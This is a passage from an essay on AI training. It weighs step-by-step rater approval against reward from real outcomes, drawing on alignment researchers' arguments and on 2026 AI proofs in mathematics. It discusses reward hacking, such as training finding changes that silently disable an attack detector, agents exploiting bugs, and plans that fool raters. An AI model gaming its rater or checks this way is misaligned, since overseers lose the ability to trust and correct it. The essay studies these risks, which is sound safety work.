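The commenter asked why an overseer couldn't give a low rating to any action whose rationale it didn't understand. Christiano answered that some actions reliably work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that an overseer who insists on understanding will never approve them. Amplification might eventually supply the explanation, but by then a more capable agent would have found other actions even harder to explain.

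The commenter then suggested letting the overseer look at the agent's past training data to see that the action works. Christiano doubted this would be enough, because training adjusts the agent's parameters over a huge number of attempts, and nobody can guarantee that an overseer studying the same data would notice everything the agent had learned.

He also conceded that overseers sometimes expect an action to go well because "stuff like X has had good consequences in the past", and he thought this kind of reasoning was too important to leave out. Without it, the agent can't compete with agents that train on outcomes. But including it can bring back the risks of hindsight, even if the overseer never uses hindsight on the action in question.

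The commenter objected that people who make their own decisions face the same risk. Someone with an imperfect detector of network attacks might try many defences, one of which happens to stop the detector from noticing attacks. The alarms stop, so the person uses that defence more. Christiano had said that people who make sophisticated decisions understand why they work, and the commenter pointed out that this isn't true of someone who relies on past success.

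The objection is fair, but the amount of trial and error matters. Suppose one change in 100,000 disables the detector without anyone noticing. A person who tries 50 changes has a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding one, while a training run that tries a million will find about ten, all of which will look like successes in the rater's records. Christiano made a related exception for people who find an action through a very powerful search, which he considered dangerous for the same reason.

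### Where experience produces good judgment

Some kinds of experience give a rater much better foresight than others. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein brought together research on biases in human judgment and research on skilled decisions in real settings. They agreed that the likely quality of an intuitive judgment depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had the opportunity to learn its regularities. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus since the 1990s that decision-making expertise exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions.

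Learning the regularities usually requires results that are prompt and clear enough to connect to a decision. Chess players get such results from every game, and programmers get them whenever they run their tests. A manager whose projects each take two years sees only 20 results in a 40-year career. Suppose the manager uses an approach with a true success rate of 70% on ten projects and one with a true success rate of 50% on the other ten. The better approach still has a 24% chance of succeeding no more often than the worse one.

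Step approval is most attractive for tasks where outcomes are slow, rare or expensive, but those are the tasks where a rater is least likely to have learned good foresight. Where results are fast and plentiful, raters can become very good at predicting them, but developers can also train the agent on the results directly, so the case for step approval there has to rest on safety.

Raters can partly get around slow feedback by learning from other people's projects and historical records, and by applying regularities learned in quicker settings. An engineer can predict how a new bridge will behave from tests on steel and concrete because a reliable theory connects those tests to the finished bridge. A rater judging a ten-year business strategy may have good evidence about each contract and each hire, but no comparable theory of how they will combine.

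## Do superhuman multi-step plans require reward from realised outcomes?

Engineers can predict how a new bridge will behave, but some plans may depend on a step that no theory, experience or explanation would lead a rater to favour. If such plans exist, there is a simple argument that agents can learn them only from outcomes:

1. Some valuable plans contain a step that the best available rater would score below an alternative, even after hearing the agent's explanation.
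2. Training on step approval alone doesn't lead an agent to those plans.
3. Nothing else in the agent's training or use supplies them.
4. So an agent will find those plans only if it trains on reward from realised outcomes.

Once the agent has explained a plan, a rater may approve it even if people wouldn't have thought of it, so the argument covers only plans whose value the rater still doesn't see. Farquhar and colleagues therefore think that MONA agents could have strongly superhuman capabilities, but that AlphaGo's Move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA. An agent can far exceed people through speed, consistency and many small improvements that a rater approves, and still miss a move whose point the rater doesn't see.

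### Would the best rater miss a good step?

Ngo thinks superhuman multi-step plans do require reward from realised outcomes. Without it, a supervisor would have to predict every mechanism the agent should learn to use, which may require the supervisor to be much more intelligent than the agent. A simple program could score AlphaGo's finished games, but Ngo estimates that having to understand the advantages of each move first would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades. He concludes that it is much easier to reward novel strategies for their outcomes than to approve them in advance.

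Shah answered that amplification and debate are supposed to produce an overseer more capable than the agent. In a debate, for example, the judge and one debater together oversee the other debater. The agent then never has to surpass its overseer, though both may surpass any unaided human. Developers would still want the agent because the overseer is too slow to do the work itself. The agent could also propose strategies that the overseer hadn't thought of but would have found with more time.

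If Shah is right, the plans that are beyond the best rater are also beyond the agent. Outcome reward would matter only to developers who want an agent more capable than its overseer. Shah accepted that these developers would be relying on the agent to generalise beyond its training, and that step-wise training probably wouldn't make it generalise much better than ordinary RL would. The evidence on assisted raters suggests that the overseer he assumes is more realistic for work that splits into checkable pieces than for judgments like AlphaZero's queen sacrifice.

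In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Byrnes gives three reasons why even a careful rater would undervalue good steps.

One obstacle is that the rater lacks context. Suppose an AI that is designing an airplane proposes to email a bolt supplier and ask what temperature its factory tempers steel at. To judge this, the rater needs to understand the design so far, aerospace engineering, and metallurgy. Confirming that the question is reasonable isn't enough, because the agent is trying to get a high score rather than to finish the airplane. The rater has to score this proposal above perhaps a million others that look similar and achieve nothing. If the rater overrates one useless proposal in a thousand, about a thousand of them will score higher than the useful one. Byrnes thinks a rater could avoid this only by redoing much of the project.

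Byrnes also expects trouble with gathering information. An AI might propose spending $225 on a laser safety standard because it is unsure of a rule. The rater can't see whether the AI is unsure, so training rewards questions that seem useful to the rater instead of ones that clear up the AI's own confusion.

The third reason is that an agent may understand something about the world that the rater doesn't. Long audits with AI help would reduce this problem, but Byrnes doubts they would eliminate it.

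He concludes that the loss of capability is "potentially infinite", meaning that this kind of AI might be unable to do anything significant. But he expects artificial general intelligence to combine actor–critic learning with a learned model of the world, much as a human brain learns over a lifetime, and he warns that his conclusion may not apply to language models. He also worries that he missed good counterarguments because he didn't look hard enough.

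His assumption matters most for the problem of context. An agent that keeps learning during a project stores what it learns in its parameters, where a rater can't read it, but an agent built on a language model keeps much of its record as text, which a second model can read in full before scoring the next step. The million useless proposals are also close to a worst case, because a pretrained agent mostly proposes sensible things. Neither point helps when the agent has a good reason that it can't put into words.

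The first premise requires a step that looks like a poor choice even as an experiment, perhaps because it is expensive or irreversible, or because nobody sees any reason to try it. Not knowing a fact in advance isn't enough. For example, nobody can predict which of a thousand compounds will cure a disease, but a rater can approve of testing them all and then developing the one that works.

### How step approval suppresses unfamiliar plans

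If the rater scores a step lower than its alternatives, step-wise training makes the agent take that step less often. Suppose a plan needs five such steps, and the agent initially takes each one 10% of the time. It then completes the plan about once in 100,000 attempts, which is often enough for large-scale training on outcomes to find it. If step-wise training reduces each probability to 1%, the agent completes the plan only once in 10 billion attempts.

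There are exceptions, since the rater may overrate a step by mistake, or approve it without understanding it because the agent has a good record. But developers can't rely on lucky mistakes, and approval based on the agent's record still depends on past outcomes. The second premise is therefore fairly secure for a plan that extends over several separately rated steps, but much weaker if the agent can plan within a single step.

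### Planning inside one long step

Suppose the agent in the two-move game must submit both moves together. It now has three options, worth 6, 2 and 9. The rater scores a complete line of play and only has to see what Hidden achieves at the end. The score trains both choices at once, so the agent learns to open with Sacrifice even though the rater would have rejected Sacrifice by itself.

If the 9 comes from a bug, the agent also learns to exploit the bug. Combining the moves turns a two-step hack into a one-step hack, which step-wise training doesn't prevent.

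Karnofsky's version of process-based supervision leaves a lot of room for multi-step planning, because the AI can think for hours in its sealed environment before each proposal. Byrnes points out that scoring the proposal rewards the AI for setting itself subgoals, planning ahead and inventing its own ways to solve problems. The rater has to make sense of only the proposal, not the thinking behind it. An agent could therefore learn superhuman methods of reasoning without being rewarded for what happens in the outside world.

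Ngo made a similar distinction between the agent's time and the world's time. Debaters can learn from the judge's final verdict, with credit assigned across the whole argument, without being rewarded for what happens when someone follows their advice. He also thought his objections were weaker for agents that only propose high-level ideas, such as scientific theories.

This approach works only if the rater can judge the finished step without seeing what it leads to. A rater can do that for a complete proof or a program with thorough tests, but not for an email that opens a two-year negotiation, however long the agent thought about it.

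### How long should a step be?

A longer step lets training coordinate more of the agent's choices but gives the rater more to judge. The table shows this for a task of 60 yes-or-no choices.

| Choices in each step | Ratings per task | Possible versions of one step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 2 |
| 5 | 12 | 32 |
| 10 | 6 | 1,024 |
| 60 | 1 | about 10<sup>18</sup> |

With one choice per step, the rater can compare both options carefully but has to foresee how each affects everything that follows. With all 60 choices in one step, the rater sees the finished work and doesn't need to predict the rest of the task, but the agent can learn any of the 10<sup>18</sup> versions that gets a high score, including versions that fool the rater. Training on the whole task at once is ordinary training on results, except that the reward is the rater's opinion of the result.

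Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to use the largest step they can within the limits set by the rater's judgment and the harm an agent could do. Most tasks have a natural step, such as one turn of a conversation or one request to a website. Shah has suggested much larger steps for agents that operate a computer, perhaps a hundred clicks instead of one.

Farquhar and colleagues suspect that several steps are harder to evaluate than one step of the same total length, because the agent can react to each response from its environment, so the rater has to consider more possible sequences of events. An hour of thinking without outside contact, followed by one proposal, should therefore be easier to judge than an hour of browsing and sending emails. It is also safer, because the rater can reject the proposal before the agent has acted on the outside world.

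Byrnes says that if developers allowed only a little opaque thinking within each step, he would stop worrying about sudden betrayals but start to doubt that the AI could do much useful work. This tradeoff gets harder as agents become more capable. They can do more harm within a step of a given length, which is a reason to shorten steps, but people also want longer plans from them.

### Learning about outcomes without being rewarded for them

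An agent can learn how the world works without reward, by predicting what it will observe next. In the two-move game, it could watch other players, learn the moves and their scores, and then work out that Sacrifice followed by Hidden earns 9. The agent has learned from outcomes, since it saw another player get the 9, but it has received no reward itself.

To use this knowledge, the agent must be trying to get the highest score. Step approval would still teach it to open with Plain, so developers would have to let its planning override its training. The planner would then pursue the 9 even if the 9 came from a bug. This is a counterexample to the third premise, but it gives up the protection that step approval was meant to provide. It also requires a very accurate model of the world. If each predicted step is right 95% of the time, a 40-step forecast is entirely right only about 13% of the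 time.

Developers could also search for a solution at the time of use. An agent that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 30,000 independent attempts. Developers don't have to reward any of these attempts, but they do need a way to recognise a successful one, so they still use an outcome to select an answer, though not to train the agent. If training has already reduced the success rate to one in 10 billion, the same 95% chance requires 30 billion attempts. If nobody can check a finished attempt, the search has to rely on somebody's estimate of which attempts look promising, and that estimate may have the same blind spot as the rater's scores.

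Plans can also come from pretraining. Farquhar and colleagues note that language models write coherent paragraphs even though their training is myopic, since they learn to predict the next piece of text. The people who wrote the training text had planned their paragraphs, and the models learned the pattern. They could learn longer plans in the same way and combine them into new ones.

Nobody knows how far this goes beyond what people have already done. Byrnes considers an AI that gets 99.999% of its training from imitating human text and the rest from RL. He expects it to plan only in ways typical of humans, which he finds reassuring, but he is highly skeptical that such training could produce an AI powerful enough to transform the world. Shah's concession about generalisation also applies, because an agent that surpasses its rater by drawing on pretraining is doing something the rater's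 scores didn't teach it.

### Two mathematical results from 2026

Mathematics is a good test case because a proof can take many surprising steps and still be easy to check at the end. If an agent writes its proof in Lean, the final check is an outcome signal, although it involves no consequences in the outside world. Lean can also confirm that an early intermediate result is valid, but someone still has to foresee whether it will help complete the proof.

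In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about a problem from 1946, which asks how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*, to at most *n*<sup>1+o(1)</sup>, where o(1) shrinks to zero as *n* grows. OpenAI (2026) reported that the model had constructed arrangements with at least *n*<sup>1+δ</sup> such pairs, for a fixed δ greater than zero and infinitely many values of *n*.

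Alon, Bloom and colleagues write in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* that perhaps most experts had believed the conjecture. A rater who shared that belief might have given a low score to the first step, looking for a counterexample. But a good rater should separate what is probably true from what is worth trying. Suppose the rater thinks the conjecture is 90% likely to be true, that an attempt to prove it has a 0.1% chance of success if it is true, and that a search for a counterexample has a 5% chance if it is false. The overall chance of success is then 0.09% for the proof attempt and 0.5% for the search, so the rater should approve of the search while expecting it to fail.

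The model also had a reason for its approach that an expert could have followed. It wrote that the best arrangements might involve enormously complex algebraic numbers, and that this complexity could be a source of counterexamples. It then wrote, "Number fields deserve a closer look." Number fields are systems of numbers that extend the ordinary fractions, for example by adding the square root of 2. Alon and colleagues say that trying to build counterexamples from them wasn't entirely new. Earlier constructions had used a single field, and a new ingredient was to use an infinite sequence of increasingly complex fields.

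Once they had the whole proof, mathematicians could understand it and even simplify it. For example, Will Sawin saw that a single prime number was enough where the model had used several. So the best raters could understand this plan after a full explanation, but that explanation was the finished proof. We don't know how the same mathematicians would have rated the idea when it was half worked out. They didn't have to rate it at that stage because the model generated the mathematics of the proof in one shot, in effect doing all its planning inside one long step.

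The second result took far more work. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of about 10,000 agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down, because a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, and formalizing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours.

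A rater in 2016 would probably have scored the opening steps of this approach low, but by 2026 one who knew the intervening papers had good reason to score them higher. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the mathematician Diego Córdoba recalls that ten years earlier "nobody believed there was a singularity", the mathematical term for such a breakdown. Opinion began to shift as partial results appeared. While most others in the field were using computer simulations, Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa then developed a technique that combines an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions into one that breaks down. The technique still required a badly behaved force, an obstacle that the AI proof overcame while relying heavily on their work.

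OpenAI also organised the search to require less foresight. It asked some groups of agents to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down, so nobody had to predict which was true. Nearly 100 agents then settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of its problems and moved agents to it from the others. Later, it used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on.

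People and a model were therefore judging unfinished work, and the group that found the proof had received this guidance, which is encouraging evidence for foresight. But the judgments steered a search and didn't train the agents, and OpenAI describes no comparison with an unguided search.

The laboratories' disclosures about training don't settle the question either. OpenAI describes the May model as a general-purpose reasoning model. It says it didn't train the model specifically for mathematics, target it at this problem or set it up to search through proof strategies. The September model had been in training since 28 August, and OpenAI moved its agents to a newer version partway through. OpenAI doesn't say in either announcement what it rewarded the models for.

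An earlier OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the researchers used general-purpose reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks, not formal verification tools. It is still unclear whether the reward came from judging finished answers or individual steps.

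These results show that AI can find long proofs that experts had failed to find for decades. They don't show that outcome reward was necessary, or that step approval would have been enough.

### When the argument holds

The third premise is too strong. Knowledge of outcomes can reach an agent through its observations, its pretraining text, its rater's experience or a check on its finished work, as well as through reward. The argument does hold for a narrower class of plans, which meet three conditions. First, the plan has several steps that the rater has to score separately, because the agent must act in the world before it can continue. Second, the rater undervalues at least one of these steps even after an explanation. Third, the agent has no model or simulator good enough to find the plan before acting on it. For these plans, somebody has to try the undervalued step, see the outcome, and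 let it change how the agent acts next time.

How often this happens depends on the task:

| Task | Do the best plans require reward from realised outcomes? |
|---|---|
| A proof, or a program with thorough tests | They need a check on the finished work, but the whole attempt can be one rated step |
| A board game | Probably, unless a search can use an evaluation that has already learned from results |
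| An engineering project based on reliable theory | Often not, if the agent can explain each step and the rater can verify it |
| A business strategy or negotiation that lasts years | Probably, for strategies that nobody can justify in advance |

The last row is the hardest case for both kinds of training. An agent can't make thousands of two-year attempts to discover a strategy that nobody understands, and if it did discover one, the people running the agent might not be able to tell the strategy from a hack.
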